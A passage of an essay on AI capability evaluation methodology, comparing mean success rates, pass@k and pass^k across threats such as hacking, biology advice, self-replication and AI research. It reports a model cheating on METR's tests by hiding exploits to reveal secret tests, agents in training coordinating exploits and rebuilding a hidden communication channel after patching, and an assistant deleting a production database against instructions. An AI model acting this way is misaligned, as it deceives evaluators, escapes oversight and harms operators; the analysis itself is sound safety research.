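An average also depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

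METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

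Suppose that in ten attempts a model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model had been unable to cheat, it might have succeeded in none of those four attempts or all of them, so its score would have been between 30% and 70%. Dropping the attempts assumes that it would have succeeded in them as often as in the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

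These differences become larger when expressed as time horizons because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer. If a model with Opus 4.5's slope went from 50% to 70% success on tasks of one length, and its odds of success rose by the same factor at every other length, its 50% horizon would more than quadruple.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable in a test of software engineering, since a program that passes stolen tests may not work. It is harder to defend in a test of hacking ability, where breaking out of the intended task may be the skill the evaluator is worried about. Evaluators have to make the same decision when they use the other ways of counting attempts.

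METR still reached a verdict based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### What an 80% average can mean

Two models can both have an 80% horizon of one hour but differ in how consistently they complete each one-hour task. One may succeed in 80% of its attempts at every task, while the other always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest. In ten attempts per task, the first would succeed at least once on practically all tasks but every time on only 11%, while both figures would be 80% for the second.

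Real models fall between these extremes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate on these tasks was close to half. It would get credit for about two thirds of them if one success were enough, and for about one third if it had to succeed every time.

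Critics of the mean can fairly object that it hides which tasks a model can do. This matters a great deal for misuse. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to concentrate on abilities that are bottlenecks for an attacker. A model that succeeds only at the bottleneck could have a low average and still be dangerous.

But the information disappears when the evaluator averages over tasks, not over attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent, the number of successes on a task captures everything that can be learned about *p* from those attempts. An evaluator who publishes each task's success rate and number of attempts lets readers calculate any of the three counts. The view is therefore defensible only if it means averaging within each task and combining tasks only where it makes sense to add their results.

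### Actors who retry

A mean over single attempts can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve, and a time horizon can't be used to correct for this. Suppose a model can try each task twice and needs only one success. If all tasks of the same length had the same success probability *p*, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 22 hours. If the model always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, a second try would add nothing. The published curve fits both cases equally well.

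Retries would often be affordable. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge, and they acknowledge that taking the best of several attempts can raise scores substantially. An evaluator worried about such attackers can still start from the mean success rate on each task, *p*, because it determines the expected cost per success.

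### Using a convention as a threshold

METR's reasons for choosing 50% explain why it is a good place to measure, but a developer setting a capability threshold needs to know how reliable a model must be to do harm. METR notes that some work is worth automating only above 98% reliability, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. Gekker and colleagues argue that thresholds should correspond to a threat and that evaluators should agree on them before testing. Evaluators can easily agree on a 50% cutoff in advance, but it corresponds to a threat only if someone has argued that succeeding on half the attempts is enough to do harm.

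The choice of success rate affects when safeguards begin. Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of almost eleven, or about 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months and this ratio stays the same, a developer who used the 80% horizon would cross any given threshold about 14 months later than one who used the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is therefore more cautious as a warning of danger. METR used it this way when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement. That judgment covered research automation and models that copy themselves and escape control, and METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

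Either cutoff can mislead if the tasks are unlike real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can complete inside companies. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This weakens the argument from total output, which depends on success rates on the work a company actually does. METR's investigation at Anthropic avoided part of the problem by estimating the overall pace of progress, but it still relied on an index of easily checked tasks that may exaggerate the improvement.

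## The view that only reliable success counts

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) that doing something once shows it was possible but does not prove an ability to do it. His example was a terrible darts player, who will still hit the bullseye now and then. Evaluators who credit a model only with tasks it completes reliably apply the same idea to AI. If a model writes one working exploit in fifty attempts, they would attribute the success to luck.

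### Ability and luck

Kikkert describes two ways in which an able person's success is robust in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*. One is control over the act, which a novice lacks when they happen to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The other is the ability to perform the act in varied circumstances. In model testing, control would presumably appear as a high success rate over repeated attempts under the same settings. A model could have that control with one prompt and set of tools but fail with many others, and an average over all of them would hide the ability.

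In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the philosophical work on abilities to models. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they work out what trying could mean for a language model. In safety tests, a model that refuses a dangerous request or misreads a badly written one has arguably not tried, so its failures are weak evidence about what it can do. The definition excludes lucky successes but allows for capabilities that show only after elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance.

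Some machine learning researchers define capability in a similar way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of success is above a threshold, δ, which is meant to exclude "lucky guesses". But δ can be any number above 0 and up to 1, so someone has to choose it, as with the τ in Cover@τ.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items. It also warns against reading much into a single failure, which may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in parsing the answer. This is a problem for the strictest version of the view, which requires success on every attempt. A single failure can be bad luck, just as a single success can be good luck, but under a rule of ten successes in ten attempts it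 cancels nine successes. Professional darts players can hit the bullseye even though they often miss it. The philosophical case supports requiring a high success rate, but not a perfect one.

### Why long operations need reliable steps

A serious cyberattack or research project can involve dozens of steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step, and one failed step ruins the whole operation, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

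| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |

To have a 90% chance of completing 20 steps, the agent needs a success rate of 99.5% on each.

This makes the one-success rule a poor guide to long operations. Suppose an operation has five stages and evaluators test each one separately. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts at every stage passes all five tests under Anthropic's one-in-ten rule. If its true success probability is 10% at each stage, it would complete the whole operation about once in 100,000 attempts.

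If someone can check each stage and repeat it before moving on, the five stages would instead take about ten attempts each, or 50 in total. Similarly, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes 20 steps 36% of the time, but 95% of the time if it can notice a failed step and retry it once. Step compounding is therefore a strong argument for reliability only when mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone.

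### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used this idea to explain METR's results. He proposed that an agent has roughly the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. Statisticians call this chance, for an agent that has not failed yet, the hazard. With a constant hazard, success rates decline with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays over time. The agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, *h*, and its success probability on a task of length *t* is:

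*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting *p* to 0.8 in the formula gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord estimated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

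The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was only 0.09. Agents with a given 50% horizon therefore seem to fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply.

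Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

*p* = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*)

Here *λ* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *κ* is lower, and rises if it is higher. Hamilton estimated *κ* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The predicted ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.322^(1/*κ*), or 0.15 when *κ* is 0.6. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls. He also noted that the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, although both curves fit the available data about equally well, so nobody can yet say with confidence how long a task a model can complete 99% of the time.

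A falling curve may not show what happens within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so averaging easy and hard tasks would produce a curve that seems to show a falling hazard even if the hazard were constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated attempts provide a better test. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a comparable two-hour task. The task length at which it succeeds twice in a row half the time should then be half its ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard rises during a task, as it would if mistakes accumulated, the two lengths should be closer together.

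After comparing only attempts from separate batches, Zhao found a smaller difference for all five frontier models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result held for three of the five frontier models that allowed this comparison. It disappeared in a separate analysis of tasks that METR had timed with human workers. Zhao warns that the data cannot confirm the assumptions behind the test, and that task difficulty for AI may grow faster than the time humans need. Accumulating mistakes remain a plausible explanation for failures on long tasks, but the evidence for this explanation is weak.

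### How consistent agents are

In τ-bench, which introduced pass^k, agents act as customer-service staff for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow written company rules while using tools that change a database. The grader then compares the database with its correct final state. The customer's request stays the same in every attempt, but the wording of the conversation varies.

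In the shop, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts on average, but it completed only 25% of requests in all eight attempts. If every request had had the same chance of success, that second figure would have been 2%. The agent must therefore have handled some requests almost every time, with its failures concentrated in the others.

Newer models still show large drops. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test based on financial auditing, ran each model eight times:

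| Model | Average success rate | Success in all four attempts | Success in all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini succeeded on every attempt at 18% of the tasks, while Kimi did so on practically none. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 87% of tasks, about twice the share it completed every time.

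*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, examines how reliability has changed over time. The first version appeared in February 2026. The final version, published later that year, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 were excluded after other researchers found errors in them. The models ran at temperature zero where the setting was available.

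The researchers scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the agent's observed success rate. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. With five attempts, one result that differs from the rest lowers the score to 0.36, and a three-two split lowers it to 0.04. The researchers also compared the agent's actions and costs between attempts. The overall reliability score combined consistency with whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results and whether it coped with rephrased instructions, tool faults and changed interfaces.

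Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the changes made after the February version. The original formula gave a task zero unless all attempts had the same result, so four successes in five scored no better than three. The researchers also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers. The main finding held after these corrections and the addition of newer models.

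Agents' pass^k scores could have risen despite this finding, because the outcome measure gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. On the tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other fourteen agents. Suppose one model always completes 20% of tasks and never completes the rest, and its successor always completes 80% and never completes the rest. Their outcome consistency is the same, but pass^5 has risen from 20% to 80%.

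A low pass^k is ambiguous too, because the agent may be erratic or may fail in the same way every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, therefore also reports how often all attempts give the same wrong answer. The distinction matters for a capability threshold because a model that completes a dangerous task in four attempts out of five is much more worrying than one that never completes it, yet both score zero if the rule requires five out of five.

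### Consistency in risk models

Some attempts to estimate risk in dollars or lives use a similar idea of capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts judge how much a model would help attackers by assuming that a given benchmark task is the hardest it can solve "consistently".

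A good reason to keep occasional successes out of the description of the model is that the method already counts attempts separately, so a capability score that includes retries would count them twice. Suppose 100 attackers make ten attempts each, with a 5% chance of success per attempt. The expected number of successes is 50. An analyst who mistakenly used the model's pass@10, which is 40%, as the chance per attempt would estimate about 400.

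However, the arithmetic requires the average chance of success per attempt, which is different from consistency. A model might also succeed in 2% of attempts at a harder attack. Over 1,000 attempts, that would add 20 successes, which experts could overlook if they considered only what the model does consistently.

### The objection that this count raises the alarm last

Pass^k is never higher than the other two counts, so an improving model will generally reach a given pass mark last under this rule. By then it may already have been dangerous for some time. A model that completes an attack in 90% of attempts on average would usually be judged unable to do so under a rule that requires ten successes in ten attempts.

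Requiring reliable success may cause a delay of only a few months. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which requiring four successes in four attempts shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average. If horizons double every four months, models would reach a given task length about five months later under this rule. The effect is limited partly because repeated attempts often have the same outcome. In another analysis Zhao cites, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases.

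A developer could also compensate for the stricter count by setting a lower threshold. On these figures, models would reach the threshold "can do four-hour tasks on average" at about the same time as "can do tasks of an hour and 40 minutes four times out of four". The objection is decisive only against developers who adopt the stricter count without adjusting the threshold, or who require many more successes in a row.

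Defenders of the strict count can reply that false alarms are harmful too. A lucky result or a grading error could delay a release, interrupt training or force a company to buy expensive security it does not need. After several false alarms, staff and regulators may stop taking real ones seriously.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the grading is. Suppose a model cannot do any of five tasks, and the rule requires at least one success in ten attempts on three of them. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the model passes less than 1% of the time. If it wrongly accepts 5%, the model passes about 32% of the time. The reply is therefore persuasive for poorly graded tests. But checking the apparent successes and repeating those tasks would expose most flukes much sooner than waiting until the model succeeds every time.

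### Reliable products and harmful acts

Customers usually need software to work every time they use it. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports pass^5 and omits pass@k because its makers don't expect people to keep retrying when they use the agents. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, call pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents at work, which should succeed on the first attempt without supervision. But the mean success rate already measures the chance of succeeding on the first attempt. A strict count is more useful when a business relies on an agent repeatedly and each failure is costly.

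The need for reliability also depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person can review its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The same is true of some dangerous capabilities. A model meant to replace a whole research team needs to work reliably or correct its own mistakes, but a model that helps a hacker can be less reliable if the hacker checks every result.

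Rabanser and colleagues take their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation, where the American regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That standard limits failures, but in a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, the catastrophic outcome is success, so an equally cautious standard would limit how often the model succeeds. Requiring the model to succeed every time before treating it as dangerous does the opposite, because it tolerates any success rate below 100%.

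Unreliable models can also do harm by failing. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent with a low pass^k may be ineffective as a weapon, but it is also unsuitable for any system where one mistake can do serious damage.

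## Who can retry, and who can tell a success from a failure

Pass@k describes real danger only if the attacker loses little with each failed attempt and someone, or some program, can recognise the successful one. If each failure sets the attacker back too much, they can't make all *k* attempts. If nobody can recognise the success, the attacker has to pick one of the *k* answers at random, which is no more likely to work than a single attempt.

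Irregular gives several reasons why failed hacking attempts often have little consequence for the attacker. A failed attack can leave the target unchanged and the way in open, it is hard to prove who was responsible, and defenders have to pick out real threats from a lot of harmless traffic. The need to recognise a success gets less attention. *CIPHER* (2026), which tests model-written cryptographic code for security flaws, objects that pass@k assumes a developer can choose the working output. Developers can't reliably tell secure code from insecure code without expert review, so the paper measures the share of all outputs that contain a flaw.

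### How quickly the benefit of retrying disappears

A failed attempt can end a search in two ways. The victim may notice it and close the way in, or the attacker may mistake it for a success and stop trying. Let *e* be the chance that a failure does either of these. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, ends the search without success with probability (1 − *p*)*e*, and otherwise leads to another attempt. If attempts are independent and the attacker has an unlimited budget, the chance of eventual success is:

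*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*)

| Success rate per attempt | *e* = 0 | *e* = 1% | *e* = 10% | *e* = 50% | *e* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

Pass@k with a large *k* is the right measure when the attacker can keep trying after every failure. If any failure ends the search, the attacker has only one attempt, so the mean success rate should be used instead. The chance that a failure ends the search, *e*, matters most to attackers who rarely succeed on a given attempt. If 1% of attempts succeed, an *e* of 1% roughly halves the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

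### Five threats

The table below applies the two conditions to five threats. Irregular's arguments support the entries for the two kinds of hacking. The biology entry draws on evidence in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The entries for self-replication and AI research, and the choice of count in every row, are inferences from the two conditions.

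| Threat | Cost of a failure | Is success visible at once? | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching software for flaws offline | Computing time | Usually | pass@k, with *k* set by the budget |
| Intruding on a monitored live network | Possibly the whole operation | Usually | pass@k with a very small *k* |
| Advising a novice in a biology laboratory | Materials and weeks of work | No | Mean success rate |
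| A model replicating itself | Depends on who is watching | Yes | pass@k for the first copy, mean success rate for further spread |
| Automated AI research | Computing and staff time | For some work | Mean success rate, or pass@k where results are easy to measure |

Someone looking for flaws in a program can often run a copy offline on their own computer, where failed attempts don't alert the victim. Success is often obvious, for example when the program reveals a file it should protect. Other results are less clear, such as a crash that may turn out to be harmless, and the work of examining them should count as part of the attacker's effort.

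The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds of six companies. One of Meta's covers "discovery and reliable exploitation" of critical flaws still unknown to defenders. "Reliable" could describe the model, which would call for a strict count, or it could describe the exploit. If a model writes a working exploit once in a hundred attempts, its user can keep that program and run it many times. An evaluator could use pass@k for writing the exploit and then test separately how dependably it works. Meta's threshold also requires the model to act before defenders find and patch the flaw, which limits *k* to the number of attempts an attacker can make in that time.

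**Intruding on a live network.** Irregular argues that when one detected failure can end an attack, the attacker's chance of success within a small number of attempts may matter more than cost. An attacker who succeeds on 10% of attempts and loses access after half of all failures has an 18% chance of eventually getting in. Pass^k would fit a narrower case, such as an intruder who must get through ten similar machines without failing once.

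Current tests can't measure *e* for this threat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which evaluators test models, have no defenders. Evaluators can measure how often a model gets through, but to estimate *e* they would also have to record how many of its failures would have set off an alarm.

An attacker can also replace some retries on the network by comparing possible actions before taking one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method in which a language model scores several possible next actions and the agent carries out only the one with the highest score. When the number of candidates increased from one to nine, success rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on τ-bench and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An intruder who used this method would make fewer mistakes that defenders could see, although these gains are modest.

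**Advising a novice.** A wrong answer in a laboratory can waste weeks of work and scarce materials, and a novice may not learn which step was wrong. In one study that CSIS describes, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a leading model as for those with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether participants completed the multistage work. Newer models might do better, but the difference between these results is a reason not to count good written answers as completed laboratory work.

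A novice can ask the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer, but this only helps if the model is usually right. Suppose the model gives either the correct answer or one tempting wrong one. Asking 11 times and taking the majority answer raises a 60% success rate to 75%, but lowers a 30% rate to 8%.

Experts in a well-equipped laboratory can work with a low success rate because they can test hundreds of designs and recognise the ones that work. CSIS reports that researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 working viruses, a success rate of about 5%. At that rate, a group that could test only five designs would have a 24% chance of at least one success. Here laboratory capacity determines *k*, and computing costs hardly matter.

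**Self-replication.** A model that tries to copy itself can presumably tell whether it has succeeded, since the copy either runs or doesn't. A stolen model running on the thief's servers could fail thousands of times without consequences. Inside a developer's systems, one failure could lead staff to shut the model down or fix the security gap it tried to use.

Discovery doesn't always end the attempts, though. According to a timeline CSIS cites, models in training at OpenAI used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. This suggests that a developer's response affects *e* as much as its monitoring does, although the incident did not involve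 self-replication.

One success is enough to make a first copy. For copies to keep spreading while defenders remove them, each must produce more than one lasting successor on average before it disappears. If a copy can make *n* attempts in that time, each with probability *p* of producing a lasting successor, the population can keep growing only if *n* × *p* is greater than 1. With a 10% success rate, each copy would need more than ten attempts.

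In automated AI research, a failed experiment wastes money and time, but there is no opponent who could use it to block the next one. Some successes are easy to recognise. For example, if a program is meant to train models faster, a company can time many versions and keep the best. Judging a new research direction may take experts months, and the total value of such work depends on the average success rate and is reduced by the effort of checking.

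Noisy measurements reduce the benefit of retrying, even when the measurements are quick. If 5% of proposed changes help, and 5% of the rest wrongly pass an experiment, only about half of the changes that pass are improvements. Evaluators would therefore also need to test whether a model meant to replace the whole team can recognise good work.

### Producing a success and recognising it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answer each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. They compared the share of problems with at least one correct answer with the share for which an automatic method chose a correct one.

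| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Correct answer chosen, by the method that improved most | 40.50% | 41.41% |

The three selection methods, a majority vote, a second model trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by those scores, all levelled off at around 100 samples. A vote can't find a rare correct answer because a more common wrong answer wins. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between pass@k and the success rate after selection the "generation-verification gap". In this experiment it grew from 42 to 57 percentage points.

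The result was much better where an automatic checker existed. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, an open model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. But the tests that identified the successes also determined the score, so a user would need tests as good as the evaluator's to reach 56%. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the tasks had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution.

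In a manual check of 105 correct answers to easier mathematics problems, the reasoning was valid in 96 cases, and it was mostly valid even on problems the model rarely solved. A better checker would therefore have had valid reasoning to find, so the plateau may reflect the selection methods of 2024 more than a permanent limit.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied checkers that make mistakes. They had models write short programs, used the original tests from two benchmarks as the checker, and ran much more extensive tests to see which of the accepted programs were correct. They generated at least 200 programs per problem from each model on one benchmark and 50 on the other.

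If a user keeps trying until a program passes, the chance that the accepted program is correct is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*), where *e* is now the chance that the checker accepts a wrong program. Allowing more attempts doesn't change this chance. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on the same two benchmarks and a third. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics. Manual graders rejected some solutions that automatic grading had accepted. This gap persisted however many samples the model produced, and it was larger on harder problems.

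How much such errors matter depends on the harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted program a value of 1 if it was correct and a penalty of up to 8 if it was wrong. When the penalty was four times the value of a success, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. At that ratio, an accepted program is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Later attempts went mainly to the harder problems, where false passes were more common. With lower penalties, some models benefited from many more attempts.

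The same calculation gives different results for different threats. Someone who tries a false exploit on their own copy of a program loses a few minutes and can resume the search, so an imperfect checker is good enough. Someone who follows a false laboratory protocol or uses a false exploit on a monitored network loses much more. The experiment covered only short programs and tests written by people, so its optimum of five attempts doesn't carry over to these cases.

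Checkers have improved since 2024. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* used its scoring method to choose among complete answers and raised the success rate on SWE-bench Lite from 23.5% to 33.0%. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the rate rose from 71.5% to 90.0% and from 52.0% to 73.3%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its models, applied the method using the same model to make the attempts and judge them. On part of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, this recovered about 70% of the gap between the success rate with one attempt and the rate with a perfect choice among three. If a model succeeded 30% of the time with one attempt and had a pass@3 of 60%, recovering 70% of the gap would raise its success rate to 51%.

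Other work improves the checks. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites research that combined several weak checkers to close part of the gap. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a model designs test inputs on which correct and incorrect programs behave differently, because random inputs often don't reveal the difference even after hundreds of runs.

This makes the second condition easier to meet, since anyone who has the model may also have a fairly good checker. But choosing among three attempts is much easier than finding one success in a hundred. A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of failures would accept about five wrong answers alongside that one success. The gains also come from tasks with clear answers and may not extend to laboratory advice.

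Evaluators can test this by letting the model make *k* attempts and choose one, then scoring only that choice. The result can't exceed pass@k, and it would apply to a user who can retry but has to rely on the model's judgement.

### One model, several threats

Hackers, novices and researchers can all use the same model, so a developer who applies one count to every test will misjudge some threats. With a large *k*, pass@k would make a model look dangerous in biology because one answer in a hundred was right, even if no novice could pick it out. The mean success rate would make the same model look harmless in cybersecurity, even though an attacker can probe a company's software a thousand times in private.

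The problem arises even within hacking. Meta has three cyber thresholds on the Frontier Model Forum's list, and each seems to need a different count, although Meta's wording specifies none:

| Meta's threshold, paraphrased | Count that fits |
|---|---|
| Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network | pass@k with few attempts, adjusted for detection |
| Automated discovery and exploitation of unknown critical flaws | pass@k with as many attempts as fit in before a patch |
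| Widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Mean success rate multiplied by the number of attempts |

The right count also depends on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum says that company frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled ones. Yet skilled attackers are better at recognising a success, so pass@k describes them best. The Forum also leaves open whether thresholds should cover the combined effect of many novices or the help a model gives one attacker. The mean success rate suits the first case, because the novices' successes add up. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, which would let evaluators choose a count for each group.

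Reporting average success and consistent success separately can change which of two models looks more dangerous. On *FinancialAuditBench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a higher average success rate than GLM-5.2 (33% against 29%), but GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight attempts on 16% of tasks, compared with 2% for DeepSeek. If a test of dangerous abilities gave the same results, DeepSeek would be the greater concern where successes add up, and GLM-5.2 where an attacker must succeed every time.

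Separate counts let developers choose whichever one produces a convenient verdict. Evaluators could prevent this by fixing the count, the value of *k* and the reason for both before testing, which would extend the rule that Gekker and colleagues propose for thresholds. The same experiments can supply all the counts, although evaluators need extra records to measure detection and the model's choice among its own attempts.

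The developer must still turn several verdicts into decisions about one model. Some safeguards can target a single threat, and CSIS suggests restricting access to models with strong hacking abilities and screening customers who order synthetic DNA. Protection against theft can't be divided by threat, because a thief gets every ability at once and can retry without supervision. It therefore makes sense to base the security of the model's weights on pass@k with a large *k*, at least for tasks where a thief could recognise success.

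A developer can reduce *k* on the public service by watching for repeated attempts. The Frontier Model Forum describes monitoring that flags users who make many increasingly specific requests about an attack technique. It also warns that users can evade automated filters by spreading their requests over several accounts, so a per-account limit may not cap an attacker's total attempts.

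## Whether a rare success can be made frequent

Limiting the number of attempts gives little protection if someone can raise the success rate of each one. Anthropic's one-in-ten rule of 2023 rested on the empirical assumption that when a model completes a dangerous task in about one attempt in ten, a modest amount of further work will usually make it succeed most of the time. A single success is an early warning if this assumption is true, but otherwise it may be luck or come from a model that will stay unreliable.

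Testing the claim requires measuring success rates before and after further training. Most published measurements come from small open models working on mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons or intrusions.

### How training makes successes more likely

The usual method is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a task, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. A common version, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, set out the calculation. Each attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 or 0, and its weight in training, called the advantage, is:

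*A* = (*R* − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. Its advantage is +2.6 and each failure's is −0.4, so training pushes the model strongly towards the successful attempt and slightly away from the others. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

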